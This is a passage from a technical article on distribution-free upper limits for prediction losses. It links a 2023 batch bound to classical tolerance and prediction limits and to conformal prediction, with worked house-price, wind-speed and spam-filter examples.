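For the California data, the left side is 0.842 and the right side is 0.9, so the limit falls. It also falls for the 20 houses with β = 50% and 90% confidence, where the two sides are 0.643 and 0.9. For the same houses with β = 80% and 80% confidence, they are 0.875 and 0.8, so the limit rises. The left side is always larger when β is at least 1 − α and the confidence is above 50%, however much calibration data there is. With the 150 California blocks and 90% confidence, the limit falls when β is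 below roughly 86% and rises when it is above.

The limit can also rise and then fall slightly as the batch grows. With 150 calibration losses, β = 90% and 90% confidence, the rank is 136 for one prediction, 142 for a batch of 100 and 141 for an endless stream. Beyond the first few predictions, the shrinking 1/m part lowers the limit, but in this case the limit stays above its value for a single prediction.

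### When every prediction must be covered

At β = 100% there are no allowed misses, so a larger batch can never lower the limit. The probability that all m future losses are at or below the k-th calibration loss is

k/(n+1) × (k+1)/(n+2) × … × (k+m−1)/(n+m).

Each added prediction multiplies the confidence for a given limit by another fraction below 1. If the limit is the largest of the n calibration losses, the confidence is n/(n+m). For the 20 houses, the limit at 90% confidence is $85,000 for one sale and $140,000 for two. For three sales, even the largest calibration error gives only 20/23, or 87.0%, so there is no finite limit at 90%.

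The help pages of EnvStats, an R package, show the same effect for an interval that runs from the smallest to the largest observation. Because this interval has a lower limit as well as an upper one, its confidence is lower than that of an upper limit alone. With 10 observations, the confidence that the interval contains all of the next m values is 82% for m = 1 and falls to 68%, 58%, 49% and 43% for m = 2 to 5 (Millard, *predIntNparConfLevel*). *Nonparametric Prediction Interval for a Continuous Distribution* (R Documentation) gives an example with 20 observations, where the confidence is 90% for the next value, 63% for all of the next five, and 98% for at least three of the five.

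A β below 100% can have the same effect in a small batch. With β = 95%, a batch of 19 or fewer allows no misses, and a batch of 20 allows one.

### Choosing m and β

The batch size should depend on how people will use the predictions. The California limits of $80,000 and $60,000 describe the same model, so the second isn't better just because it is lower. It allows one error in five to exceed $60,000, and a family selling a single house can't tell whether its house will have one of those larger errors. For that family, m = 1 is the right choice. The endless stream suits a bank that values thousands of houses and can absorb some large errors.

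A limit for one batch size may not hold for another. For the 20 houses with β = 50%, the limit for two sales is $35,000. If the user keeps that limit for three sales, the probability that fewer than two of the three errors are under it is 21%, more than twice the 10% allowed. If the number of sales is uncertain, the user can compute the rank for each possible number and take the highest. For two to seven sales, the highest is rank 18, which gives a limit of $60,000. This works only if the number of sales doesn't depend on the errors. It would depend on them if, for example, the company stopped using the model after a bad prediction.

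Suppose a hospital computes a limit for a batch of 30 patients at 90% confidence, then reuses it every month for a year. The limit has at most a 10% chance of failing in each month, so the expected number of failed months is at most 1.2. But all twelve months depend on the same calibration set, and if that set contains unusually easy cases, the limit will be too low every month. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the whole year should treat the year's patients as a single batch or collect new calibration data during the year.

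It helps to choose β as a number of allowed misses, since the formula uses that number. In a batch of 30, β = 78% and β = 80% both require 24 covered losses, while 81% requires 25. Allowing even one miss can greatly reduce the sample needed. For the EnvStats interval at 95% confidence, RDocumentation lists 193 observations if all of the next five values must be inside, but only 30 if four are enough. A higher β also raises the limit. For a batch of 100 California blocks at 80% confidence, Hult and colleagues found a limit of $25,000 for half of the errors and $48,000 for three quarters.

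The approximation also shows whether more calibration data is worth collecting. With n = 150 and m = 30, five sixths of the variance comes from the batch, so doubling the calibration set would shrink the margin above β by only about 4%. For an endless stream, the same doubling would shrink the margin by 29%. Hult and colleagues add that when n is already large, it is better to move some of the calibration examples into the training set, because a better model lowers the losses themselves.

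## How does the bound relate to classical tolerance and prediction limits?

Statisticians had worked out most of this bound, in separate pieces, by the late 1970s. They call a limit a confidence bound, a tolerance limit or a prediction limit, depending on what it has to cover. For the 20 houses, each is a calibration error chosen by its rank, and sometimes they are the same error.

### Three readings of one limit

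The 19th smallest of the 20 house-price errors is $85,000, and it can serve as a limit of each kind.

A confidence bound on a quantile limits one unknown number, such as the 80% quantile of the errors on all houses of this type. The binomial count for an endless stream gives a 6.9% probability that this quantile is above the 19th smallest calibration error, $85,000, so $85,000 is an upper bound on it at 93.1% confidence.

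A tolerance limit concerns a share of the population. For example, with 93.1% confidence, at least 80% of all houses of this type have errors of $85,000 or less.

A prediction limit applies to a stated number of future observations. The probability that the next error is $85,000 or less is 19/21, or 90.5%. The probability that at least four of the next five errors are $85,000 or less is 90.9%.

The confidence bound and the tolerance limit have the same 93.1% confidence because they describe the same event. Let F(ℓ) be the share of the population at or below ℓ, and let q be the β-quantile, the smallest value with F(q) ≥ β. Since F never decreases, F(ℓ) ≥ β exactly when ℓ ≥ q. A one-sided tolerance limit is therefore an upper confidence bound on a quantile. In an endless stream of independent losses, the share at or below ℓ converges to F(ℓ), so the m → ∞ limit of Hult and colleagues is exactly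 this tolerance limit.

In finance, a quantile of a loss is called value-at-risk. An upper confidence bound on a bank's 99% value-at-risk is a tolerance limit with β = 99%. Hult and colleagues note that many methods of estimating value-at-risk assume a shape for the loss distribution or hold only for large samples.

Proschan's comparison of intervals for normal data shows that "tolerance interval" has also had a looser meaning. It separates intervals that contain a proportion p of the population on average from intervals that contain at least p in a stated share of repeated samples. The bound for a single prediction is the first kind, because the next loss is at or below ℓ with probability F(ℓ) given the calibration set, and averaging F(ℓ) over all calibration sets gives the overall probability that the next loss is covered. For the 19th error, the average share covered and the probability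 of covering the next loss are both 90.5%. But the share covered varies a lot between calibration sets, and in 39% of them the 19th error covers less than 90% of houses.

### A question from the factory floor

Confidence bounds on quantiles came first. Wilks (1948), *Order statistics*, cites a 1936 paper by William Thompson on confidence ranges for the median of a population of unknown form and a 1940 table of such intervals by K. R. Nair. The tolerance limit came from industry. Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on setting limits for mass-produced parts. Shewhart (1931) listed narrower tolerance limits among the advantages of a controlled process, along with uniform quality even when the inspection test destroys the part. For example, testing a fuse by blowing it destroys it, so any guarantee about a lot of fuses has to come from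 a sample.

Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton, met Shewhart in the early 1930s. According to Mosteller (1968), in *Wilks, S. S.*, Shewhart asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots. Wilks borrowed the name "tolerance limits" from the engineers' term for the permitted range of a part's dimensions, and in 1941 he showed that two order statistics of a large enough sample can serve as these limits for any continuous distribution. The paper concerned the sample sizes that such guarantees need. For example, 59 observations are needed for the largest to be an upper limit for at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence. *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of scientific biography, describes tolerance limits as confidence limits for the location of a fraction of the distribution, instead of for a parameter such as its mean.

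In Mosteller's example with 10 observations, the probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and the largest. The observations divide the population into 11 gaps, nine of which lie between these two extremes. The share of the population in any nine gaps has the same distribution as the share in the lowest nine, which is the share below the 9th smallest observation. So the interval contains less than 80% of the population as often as a one-sided limit at the 9th smallest observation would, with probability P[Binomial(10, 0.8) ≥ 9] = 0.376.

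Losses need only an upper limit, because nobody needs protection from errors that are too small. The interval from $2,000 to $140,000 contains 19 of the 21 gaps around the house-price errors, so it covers 80% of houses with 93.1% confidence, the same as the one-sided limit of $85,000. The one-sided limit is $55,000 lower because it includes the gap below the smallest error and can leave out one more gap at the top.

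Wilks also derived limits for normal populations from the sample mean and standard deviation, and calculated how efficient the order-statistic limits are by comparison. Normal limits make better use of the data when the population is normal. The house-price errors have a mean of 29.85 and a standard deviation of 33.5, and a normal curve with those values puts about 19% of its probability below zero, although absolute errors can't be negative.

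Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, turned the theory into graphs for samples of up to 500. The graphs solve

1 − α = I_β(n − m + 1, m)

for β, where I is the incomplete beta function, the probability that a beta variable with the two parameters in brackets is at most β. Murphy's letters clash with the ones used here. His α is the confidence, and his m is the number of gaps left outside the limits. With k as the rank of a one-sided limit and α as the allowed failure probability, the equation becomes α = I_β(k, n + 1 − k), which is the condition for the endless stream. For 20 houses, two excluded gaps and 90% confidence, the solution is about 0.82. The 19th error therefore covers at least 82% of houses at that confidence.

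### A second sample of finite size

In 1942 Wilks considered a second sample of N observations instead of the whole population. He derived the probability that at least a fraction N₀/N of the second sample would lie above the r-th smallest value of a first sample of n, and the probability that at least that fraction would lie between two order statistics of the first sample. Reversing the sign of every observation turns "above the r-th smallest" into "below the r-th largest". With N = m and N₀ = ⌈mβ⌉, the first problem then becomes the one Hult and colleagues solve for the calibration loss of rank k = n + 1 − r.

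Campbell and Hollander (1977), in *Prediction Intervals with the Dirichlet Prior*, quote the two-sided result for the interval from the smallest to the largest of n observations. The probability that exactly N₀ of N future observations fall inside it is

n(n − 1)(N − N₀ + 1) · N! · (N₀ + n − 2)! / (N₀! · (N + n)!).

This is the beta-binomial distribution with parameters (N; n − 1, 2), which also describes how many future losses fall at or below a calibration loss of rank n − 1. With five observations and one to come, the probability that the new one falls inside the interval is 2/3, because four of the six gaps formed by the observations lie inside it. Wilks thus covered finite batches a year after he covered the whole population, although he assumed independent draws from a continuous distribution.

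### Several dimensions and tied values

Abraham Wald extended the method in 1943 to data with more than one measurement per item, by cutting the data one variable at a time. Suppose the house-price model also predicts how long each house will take to sell, so each house has a price error and a timing error. The analyst sets the price limit at the largest of the 20 price errors, sets that house aside, and sets the timing limit at the largest timing error among the other 19. Each cut removes one of 21 regions, leaving 19 in which both errors are within their limits. With 93.1% confidence, these 19 regions together hold at least 80% of all houses. For a single variable, setting the limit at the 19th-smallest error instead of the 20th gives the same confidence.

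In *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, Tukey (1947) generalised Wald's principle to many ways of dividing the range of a population into n + 1 blocks. The share of the population in any k of the blocks follows the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever their shape, as long as the analyst fixes the cutting rule in advance. Tukey proved this for distributions with a continuous cumulative distribution function, even if they have no continuous density. He explained that this extension is necessary for multivariate problems even when the population is multivariate normal.

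In 1945, Scheffé and Tukey dealt with discontinuous distributions, in which values can tie. They found that the confidence is at least its value for continuous data if the limits themselves count as covered, and at most that value if they don't. For example, if the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a limit of 0 covers every right answer when "covered" means "at or below the limit" and no answers when it means "below the limit". Hult and colleagues use "at or below", so ties can raise their limit's confidence but can't lower it.

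### Counting exceedances

Hydrologists and engineers came to the same distribution through a different question, which was how often future floods or winds would exceed a past record. In 1950, E. J. Gumbel and Hermann von Schelling published the distribution of the number of exceedances.

Benjamin Epstein followed in 1954 with tables for two samples of the same size n, for n from 2 to 15 and for 20. His formula for the probability that exactly x values in the second sample exceed the r-th smallest value in the first is

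C(n−x+r−1, r−1) · C(n−r+x, x) / C(2n, n).

Setting m = n, k = r and b = n − x in the beta-binomial formula for the chance that exactly b of m future losses are at or below the k-th calibration loss gives Epstein's formula. Only the first factor looks different, coming out as C(n−x+r−1, n−x) instead of C(n−x+r−1, r−1). These are equal because choosing n − x items is the same as leaving out the other r − 1. Epstein's tables therefore give this bound's confidence when the batch is as large as the calibration set.

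One of Epstein's identities states that, for two samples of size n, the probability that at most n − r values in the second exceed the r-th smallest of the first is exactly one half. This event occurs when the r-th smallest value of the second sample is below the r-th smallest of the first, and the two values are equally likely to be in either order. So if a user sees that 15 of the 20 house-price errors are $35,000 or less and promises the same for 15 of the next 20, the promise has a 50% chance of failing. At 90% confidence, the limit for 15 of the next 20 is the 19th smallest error, $85,000.

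*The Theory of Exceedances* (Rich, 1968), a report for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, gives the general formula for any past and future sample sizes. Rich applied it to the highest wind speed recorded 10 metres above the ground at Cape Kennedy in each of the 17 years from 1950 to 1966. The two highest were 62 and 60 knots. The probability that no year's peak exceeds 62 knots in the next four years is 0.810, and for 60 knots it is 0.648. The probability that exactly one year's peak exceeds 60 knots is 0.273, so the probability that at most one does is about 0.92. A launch pad designer who can accept one year in four above the limit therefore gets a limit of 60 knots at 92% confidence, which is the bound for n = 17, m = 4 and β = 75%.

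The fifth and sixth highest recorded peaks were both 53 knots, so the formula gives two probabilities that no year exceeds that speed. Rich advised quoting the range, 0.228 to 0.304, for the chance that all four future peaks are less than 53 knots. By Scheffé and Tukey's result, the confidence that all four are at or below 53 is at least 0.304, and the confidence that all four are strictly below it is at most 0.228. Rich also proposed a smooth interpolation for speeds between two recorded values, such as 61 knots, and described it as her own invention. The interpolated figure has no distribution-free guarantee, because the chance of exceeding 61 knots depends on how the winds are distributed between 60 and 62.

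The same report describes a use close to model evaluation. Engineers simulated 100 Saturn rocket flights under varying conditions and calculated how much reserve fuel each one needed. They set the reserve for one future flight to the largest of these 100 amounts, which gives a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%, of running short. This is the bound for one prediction at the highest rank. It requires the real flight to be exchangeable with the simulated ones, so its validity depends on how accurate the simulator is.

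Rich derived two large-sample limits. If only the future sample grows, the share of it that exceeds a given past value follows a beta distribution, which gives the tolerance limit. If both samples are large and equal in size, the largest past value is exceeded exactly x times with probability about (1/2)^(x+1). For example, if a company finds the worst loss among 10,000 calibration examples and then makes 10,000 more predictions, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will have a larger loss and a 25% chance that at least two will, even if the data distribution has not changed.

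### Fligner and Wolfe

Hult and colleagues name a 1976 paper by Michael Fligner and Douglas Wolfe as the precursor of their method. The paper builds on the probability integral transformation. If a random quantity has a continuous cumulative distribution function F, then F evaluated at that quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Fligner and Wolfe replaced F with the empirical distribution function of the first sample, which gives the share of that sample at or below a value. For the i-th smallest future loss, this share is j/n, where j is the number of calibration losses at or below that loss, the same j as in the counting proof of the bound.

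They also proved a "coverage property" for this function. The number of first-sample values between the p-th and q-th smallest values of the second sample has the same distribution as the number below its (q − p)-th smallest. For example, in the ten patterns of three calibration losses and two future losses, the number of calibration losses between the two future ones is 0 in four patterns, 1 in three, 2 in two and 3 in one. The number below the smaller future loss has the same frequencies. This property lets an analyst turn a one-sided prediction interval into a two-sided one without a new calculation.

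According to Campbell and Hollander, the 1976 paper also reviewed Wilks's results, added further prediction intervals and extended them to discontinuous distributions. Fligner and Wolfe then published prediction intervals for the median of a future sample in 1979. When β = 50% and the batch has an odd number of losses, the loss that the bound must cover is the median.

### Limits without any calibration data

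Every limit so far needs calibration data. Campbell and Hollander removed that requirement by adding prior information. They used a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over whole distributions that Thomas Ferguson had introduced in 1973. The analyst supplies a guess G at the distribution of the losses and a weight w, which acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the guess. After n real observations, the next one is at or below x with probability

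(w · G(x) + number of observations at or below x) / (w + n).

Each new observation is added to the count before the next is predicted, as in the Pólya urn. The number of future observations at or below x therefore has a beta-binomial distribution, whose parameters combine the guess and the data.

Suppose experience with an older model suggests that 90% of house-price errors are $48,000 or less, and the analyst gives this guess a weight of 10. With no calibration data, the probability that the next two errors are both within $48,000 is 9/10 × 10/11 = 81.8%. Of the 20 calibration errors, 17 are within $48,000, which lowers the probability to 26/30 × 27/31 = 75.5%. The classical calculation, which uses only the 20 errors, gives 66.2%.

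In Campbell and Hollander's example, five machines failed after 48.7, 49.3, 49.5, 51.4 and 51.6 months. By Wilks's formula, the probability that a sixth machine fails between 48.7 and 51.6 months is 2/3. They then added a guess that lifetimes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 months and a standard deviation of 1.25, which alone gives a probability of 0.7505. The combined result depends on the weight given to this guess, which the analyst has to choose. It is 0.675 with a weight of 5 and 0.720 with a weight of 20. Including the two endpoints raises the 0.675 to 0.875, because a Dirichlet process puts positive probability on the exact values already observed.

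As the prior weight shrinks to zero, the probability for the five machines falls to 0.6, not the classical 2/3, because a process with no prior weight puts all its probability on values already observed, and three of the five lie strictly between the endpoints. For an upper limit on losses, the classical bound corresponds to a prior weight of 1 placed entirely on the largest possible loss. The urn then gives a probability of k/(n + 1) that the next loss is at most the k-th smallest calibration loss. In this sense, the distribution-free bound is equivalent to adding one loss of the largest possible size to the calibration losses.

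Campbell and Hollander showed that the coverage property fails for Dirichlet samples. In their counterexample with two draws, the average share of the guess below the smaller draw is 5/12 and the average share below the larger is 7/12, but the property requires the second to be twice the first. Two-sided limits therefore need their own derivation, and they suggested finding these limits by trial and error on a computer. A larger drawback is that the 75.5% probability for the two houses holds on average over the distributions that the guess makes plausible. If the new model is much worse than the old one, the true probability can be far lower. The classical bound does not have this weakness.

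### What the 2023 paper added

The probability a(k), the finite batch and the endless stream all appeared in earlier work. Hult and colleagues extended the result from independent draws to exchangeable ones, and they point out that this loses no precision. The extension covers their California experiment, in which they drew the calibration blocks without replacement.

Exchangeability makes the endless stream harder to interpret. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to picking a distribution at random and then drawing independent values from it. If a model is deployed permanently in one randomly chosen city, the bound applies to the quantile of that city's errors, not of all cities' errors combined, and the confidence is an average over the cities that could have been chosen. Hult and colleagues say that reading the bound as a confidence interval needs more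 caution in this case.

The LAL-curve plots the limit against α for a given model, whereas Murphy's graphs contain no data and show the share of the population covered for samples of different sizes. Each point on the LAL-curve is a separate guarantee, and they may not all hold at once.

They also applied the method to the losses of a fitted model. Each prediction has a single loss, so even a model that outputs an image or a set of class probabilities needs only a one-sided limit, and the analyst doesn't have to build Tukey's regions in many dimensions. The loss determines which failures count. Unlike Campbell and Hollander's method, theirs doesn't use prior information, so it gives no finite limit for an unbounded loss when the calibration set is too small.

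Hult and colleagues call their limit for a finite batch a variant of a tolerance interval, while Campbell and Hollander call the same kind of limit a prediction interval. The table uses "prediction limit" for any limit on a finite batch and gives an example of each limit for the 20 houses, with its exact confidence.

| Classical object | Batch size m | Target fraction β | Example for the 20 houses |
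|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound on a quantile | endless | the level of the quantile | 80% quantile: $85,000 (93.1%) |
| One-sided tolerance limit | endless | the share of the population to cover | 80% of houses: $85,000 (93.1%) |
| Prediction limit for one observation, or tolerance limit on average | 1 | any | next house: $85,000 (90.5%) |
| Prediction limit for all of m observations | m | 100% | both of the next two: $140,000 (90.9%) |
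| Prediction limit for at least i of m observations | m | i/m | four of the next five: $85,000 (90.9%) |
| Prediction limit for the median of a future sample | m, odd | 50% | three of the next five: $48,000 (93.0%) |
| Limit with at most x exceedances in an equal-sized sample | n | 1 − x/n | 15 of the next 20: $85,000 (95.4%) |

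## How does the bound relate to conformal prediction?

Conformal prediction attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction, such as a price range around a price estimate, and gives a probability that the set contains the truth. It takes the limit for a single future loss (m = 1) and converts it into a set of answers. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the method in the late 1990s. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced its split version, which calibrates on held-out data.

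### Turning a limit into a set of answers

Split conformal prediction needs a score, which is a loss that the user can compute for any example and possible label. It works as follows.

1. Compute the scores of the n calibration examples, using their true labels.
2. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.
3. For a new example, compute the score that each possible label would have, and return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

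For the 20 houses at α = 10%, the rank is 19 and the threshold is $85,000, the limit already found for one future loss. Suppose the model predicts $400,000 for a new house. The score of a possible sale price is its distance from this prediction, so the set contains every price from $315,000 to $485,000. It contains the true price exactly when the model's error is $85,000 or less, so both events have probability 19/21, or 90.5%.

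The same steps work for a classifier. If the score is one minus the model's probability for a label, a threshold of 0.7 returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph of a large grey canine might then get the set {wolf, dog}, to use an example from *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025).

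If the scores have no ties, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P[the set contains the true label] < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

This restates the result of Hult and colleagues for a single prediction. With ties, only the lower bound holds in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but not how large the prediction sets can be. A poor model gets wide intervals because its errors are large.

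The 18th smallest error, $60,000, covers 90% of the 20 calibration houses, but a new house's error falls within it with probability only 18/21, or 85.7%. This is why the rank uses n + 1 instead of n. To reach 90% for a new house, the threshold must cover at least (1−α)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration scores. Here that is 94.5%, so the threshold must be at least the 19th smallest error.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the set from a permutation test, which checks whether data are consistent with exchangeability. If a candidate price $70,000 away from the prediction were the true price, its error would be the third largest of 21. Under exchangeability, an error ranks in the top three with probability 3/21, or 14.3%. This is above 10%, so the test doesn't reject the candidate and it stays in the set. A price $90,000 away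 would have the second largest error. An error ranks in the top two with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, so the test rejects that price.

Tibshirani and colleagues study a more general version, full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate label with that candidate added to the data. This lets the same examples serve for both training and calibration, but it can take a great deal of computation. Hult and colleagues' batch bound is closer to the split version because it treats the model as fixed.

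### What the extra step requires

The user can construct the set in step 3 only if they can compute the score of every candidate label before knowing the true one. A bound on future losses doesn't require this. For example, if an expert rates how harmful the mistakes in each of a model's answers are, the bound can apply to those ratings, but the user can't construct a set of answers to the next question from them.

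The score also determines the shape of the set. In one experiment, Hult and colleagues use an undershoot loss, which counts only how far the truth lies above the prediction. Limiting this loss to $40,000 gives a set that extends up to $40,000 above the prediction and has no lower limit.

A limit on the absolute error gives every house an interval of the same width. Marques F. describes an alternative, conformalized quantile regression, for a model that predicts a low and a high price. The score is how far the true price falls outside this range, and it is negative if the price is inside. If the predicted range is $350,000 to $450,000 and the threshold is $20,000, the interval is $330,000 to $470,000. A house in a more uniform neighbourhood could get a narrower interval.

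Any score fixed in advance gives the same coverage guarantee, so coverage can't show which score is better. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* therefore compares scores by the average number of labels in the prediction set. It attributes a departure from the target coverage to chance or a programming mistake.

### Using one threshold for many predictions

A company that computes a threshold of $85,000 will normally use it for many houses, but "90% coverage" doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten of the resulting sets will contain the true price. Reading it that way confuses α with 1 − β, the share of the batch that may miss.

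By the theorem of Marques F., the number of the next m sets that contain the truth has the same beta-binomial distribution as in the batch bound, with k equal to the conformal rank b = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. For the 20 houses and a batch of ten, an average of 9.05 sets contain the truth. All ten contain it with probability 43.7%, but at least three miss it with probability 9.5%. If each set independently had a 90.5% chance of containing the truth, these probabilities would be 36.8% and 6.2%. The shared threshold makes both very good and very bad batches more likely.

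As m grows, the share of sets that contain the truth tends to a random value with a beta distribution, whose parameters are b and n + 1 − b. The theorems in Marques F.'s paper give the second parameter as ⌈α(n+1)⌉, which is too large whenever α(n+1) is not a whole number. The proofs use n + 1 − b, which equals α(n+1) rounded down. For the 20 houses, α(n+1) is 2.1, so the correct parameters are 19 and 2, and the average share is 19/21, or 90.5%. The printed parameters, 19 and 3, would give an average of 19/22, or 86.4%, which contradicts the guarantee of at least 90%.

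### Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage

Marginal coverage is the probability that a new prediction set contains the true value, averaged over possible calibration sets. Calibration-conditional coverage is the share of future cases that the threshold from one particular calibration set covers. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, made this distinction for conformal methods and called a method (ε, δ)-valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, it covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. This is a tolerance limit with β = 1 − ε and α = δ, and an appendix derives the result from the classical theory of tolerance regions.

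The marginal guarantee fixes only the average of the calibration-conditional coverage. For the 20 houses, the threshold covers less than 90% of all houses if at least 19 of the 20 calibration errors fall below the true 90% quantile, which gives the 39% found earlier:

P[Binomial(20, 0.9) ≥ 19] = 0.39.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes the coverage of a deployed model as a single draw from a beta distribution. It reports that with 30 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 85% and about a 4% chance of being below 80%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that with 100 examples, around 46% of thresholds cover less than 90% of future cases and around 10% cover less than 86%.

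The table gives the exact probabilities for independent losses without ties.

| Calibration examples n | Rank for 90% | Average coverage | Probability that coverage is below 90% | Probability that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 39% | 17.6% |
| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 41% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 48% | below 0.01% |

The probability of falling short is 46% here and approaches one half as n grows, because the average moves down to 90% and the distribution becomes symmetric around it. More data make the shortfalls smaller, as the last column shows, but not rarer.

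An unlucky calibration set harms every later batch that uses its threshold. The size of this effect can be calculated with a Pólya urn. Before any sales, the chance that the next price falls inside its set is 90.5%. If only seven of the first ten prices fall inside, the chance for the eleventh drops to 26/31, or 83.9%. If all ten do, it rises to 29/31, or 93.5%. The chance changes because the early results are evidence about whether the 20 calibration houses were unusually easy to price.

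One remedy is to add each new error to the calibration set and recompute the threshold before the next prediction. Whether the next price falls outside its set then depends only on the rank of its error among all the errors so far. For exchangeable errors without ties, these successive ranks are independent, so a bad start doesn't make later misses more likely. Vovk notes that conformal prediction has an especially strong form of validity in this online setting, but that machine-learning applications much more often calibrate once and predict in bulk. Updating the threshold this way also requires the true answers to arrive quickly, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

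### Evidence from spam filtering

Vovk tested a conformal spam filter on 4,601 messages. In each of eight runs, he randomly split them into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target error rate of 5%. The error rates on the test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%.

The beta-binomial distribution gives a standard deviation of about one percentage point in this design, with about half of the variance coming from the finite test set. A rate of 7.7% is therefore unusually high. Vovk notes that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors, and that the eight runs were not fully independent because they reused the same messages.

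The overall miss rate in the experiment was close to the target, but it also averaged over two classes. The filter missed the true label for 9.1% of spam messages and only 3.6% of legitimate ones. Computing a separate threshold for each class brought the two rates to 5.2% and 5.1%. A high-probability guarantee for the whole population still allows misses to concentrate in one group.

The approach can't give useful guarantees for individuals. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every value of a continuous feature, for any data distribution, its intervals for a numerical label must be infinitely long with probability at least 90%.

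### When the conditional guarantee fails

The beta distribution of calibration-conditional coverage requires independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability isn't enough, although it is enough for the marginal guarantee. Suppose a street has 21 houses and a valuer picks 20 at random for calibration. The threshold from those 20 either covers the one remaining house or doesn't, so the calibration-conditional coverage is either 100% or 0%, and it is 0% with probability 2/21.

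The batch guarantee doesn't have this problem, because it needs only exchangeability.

Full conformal prediction has no general calibration-conditional guarantee like that of the split version, even with independent data. Vovk left this question open, and Angelopoulos and colleagues settled it with a counterexample. For any data with a continuous feature, they construct a score for which full conformal prediction covers no future cases on a fraction of data sets that approaches at least α as n grows. With α = 10%, about one user in ten would get sets that never contain the truth, while average coverage over users would still be at least 90%. The score is artificial, and they expect that ordinary scores often behave much better, but the example shows that a marginal guarantee alone doesn't rule out a calibration set that leads to no coverage.

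### Raising the rank

A user who wants a batch guarantee from a conformal method can keep steps 1 and 3 and use the batch bound's rank in step 2.

For the 20 houses, suppose the user wants at least nine of the next ten sets to contain the true price. If the threshold is the 19th smallest calibration error, as in conformal prediction, the probability of missing this goal is 25.1%. With the largest error as the threshold, it is still 10.3%, so no calibration error is a large enough threshold for 90% confidence. The largest error is enough for 85% confidence, but using it raises the threshold from $85,000 to $140,000 and widens the interval around each prediction from $170,000 to $280,000.

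For an endless stream of predictions, the binomial count replaces the beta-binomial one. Vovk first gives a simple method based on Hoeffding's inequality, then the exact binomial condition. With 999 calibration examples and a nominal error rate of 5%, the simple method guarantees at 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 8.9%. The exact condition lowers this limit to about 6.2%.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues apply the same correction to small calibration sets. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence, and a root-finding routine returns the lowest rank that achieves both. With 100 examples, a minimum coverage of 90% and 95% confidence, the rank is 96 instead of 91. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the correction as running ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level. Here, a user of standard software could get the same rank by requesting 95% coverage,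 because ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = 96.

In Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues' paper, the equation for the root-finding step has 1 − α where it should have α, as a formula in their appendix confirms. Implementing the printed equation for this case gives rank 86, which covers less than 90% of future cases for 93% of calibration sets. Their simulated results match the correct equation.

How much the higher rank widens the intervals depends on the amount of calibration data and the tail of the scores. In the simulations, where the model's errors follow a normal distribution, moving from rank 91 to rank 96 widens the intervals by about 19%. With 1,000 examples, the rank rises from 901 to about 916 and the intervals widen by only about 5%. House prices have a heavier tail, and moving up one rank at the top of the 20 errors widens the interval by 65%.

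Conformal prediction makes a classifier's prediction sets contain the right label more often by adding labels to them. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* uses an image classifier that picks the right one of 1,000 classes 76.15% of the time. A set with only the top label would miss almost a quarter of the images, so 90% coverage requires several labels for many of them. As the allowed error rate approaches zero, the sets grow to include nearly every class. In a yes/no problem, a set with both labels doesn't help anyone decide.

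Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence if the prediction sets become too large. Lowering the minimum can make the correction very small. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, a minimum of 85% requires rank 92, one above the usual conformal rank. The user can also keep the usual threshold, at rank 91, and calculate its guarantee, which is coverage of at least 86% at 90% confidence.

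### Which guarantee to report

Marginal coverage is simpler. It involves one percentage and needs only exchangeability, and without ties the true coverage is within 1/(n+1) of the target. It suits someone selling a single house or a company that recalibrates often. If the company fits hundreds of models, each with its own calibration data, the good and bad thresholds average out.

A hospital that calibrates a model once and uses it for five years relies on a single calibration set, so a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets suits it better than one that holds on average. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which is about predicting the set of states a system can reach, uses this calibration-conditional form because coverage varies from one calibration set to the next.

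Vovk concludes that users with little data must settle for the marginal guarantee, because larger calibration sets provide the conditional one automatically. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) argue that the marginal guarantee is least informative for small samples. Both points are correct. With 20 houses, no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage at 90% confidence, consistent with Vovk's conclusion. But the usual threshold guarantees 82% coverage at that confidence, and a user deciding whether to rely on the model should know that figure.

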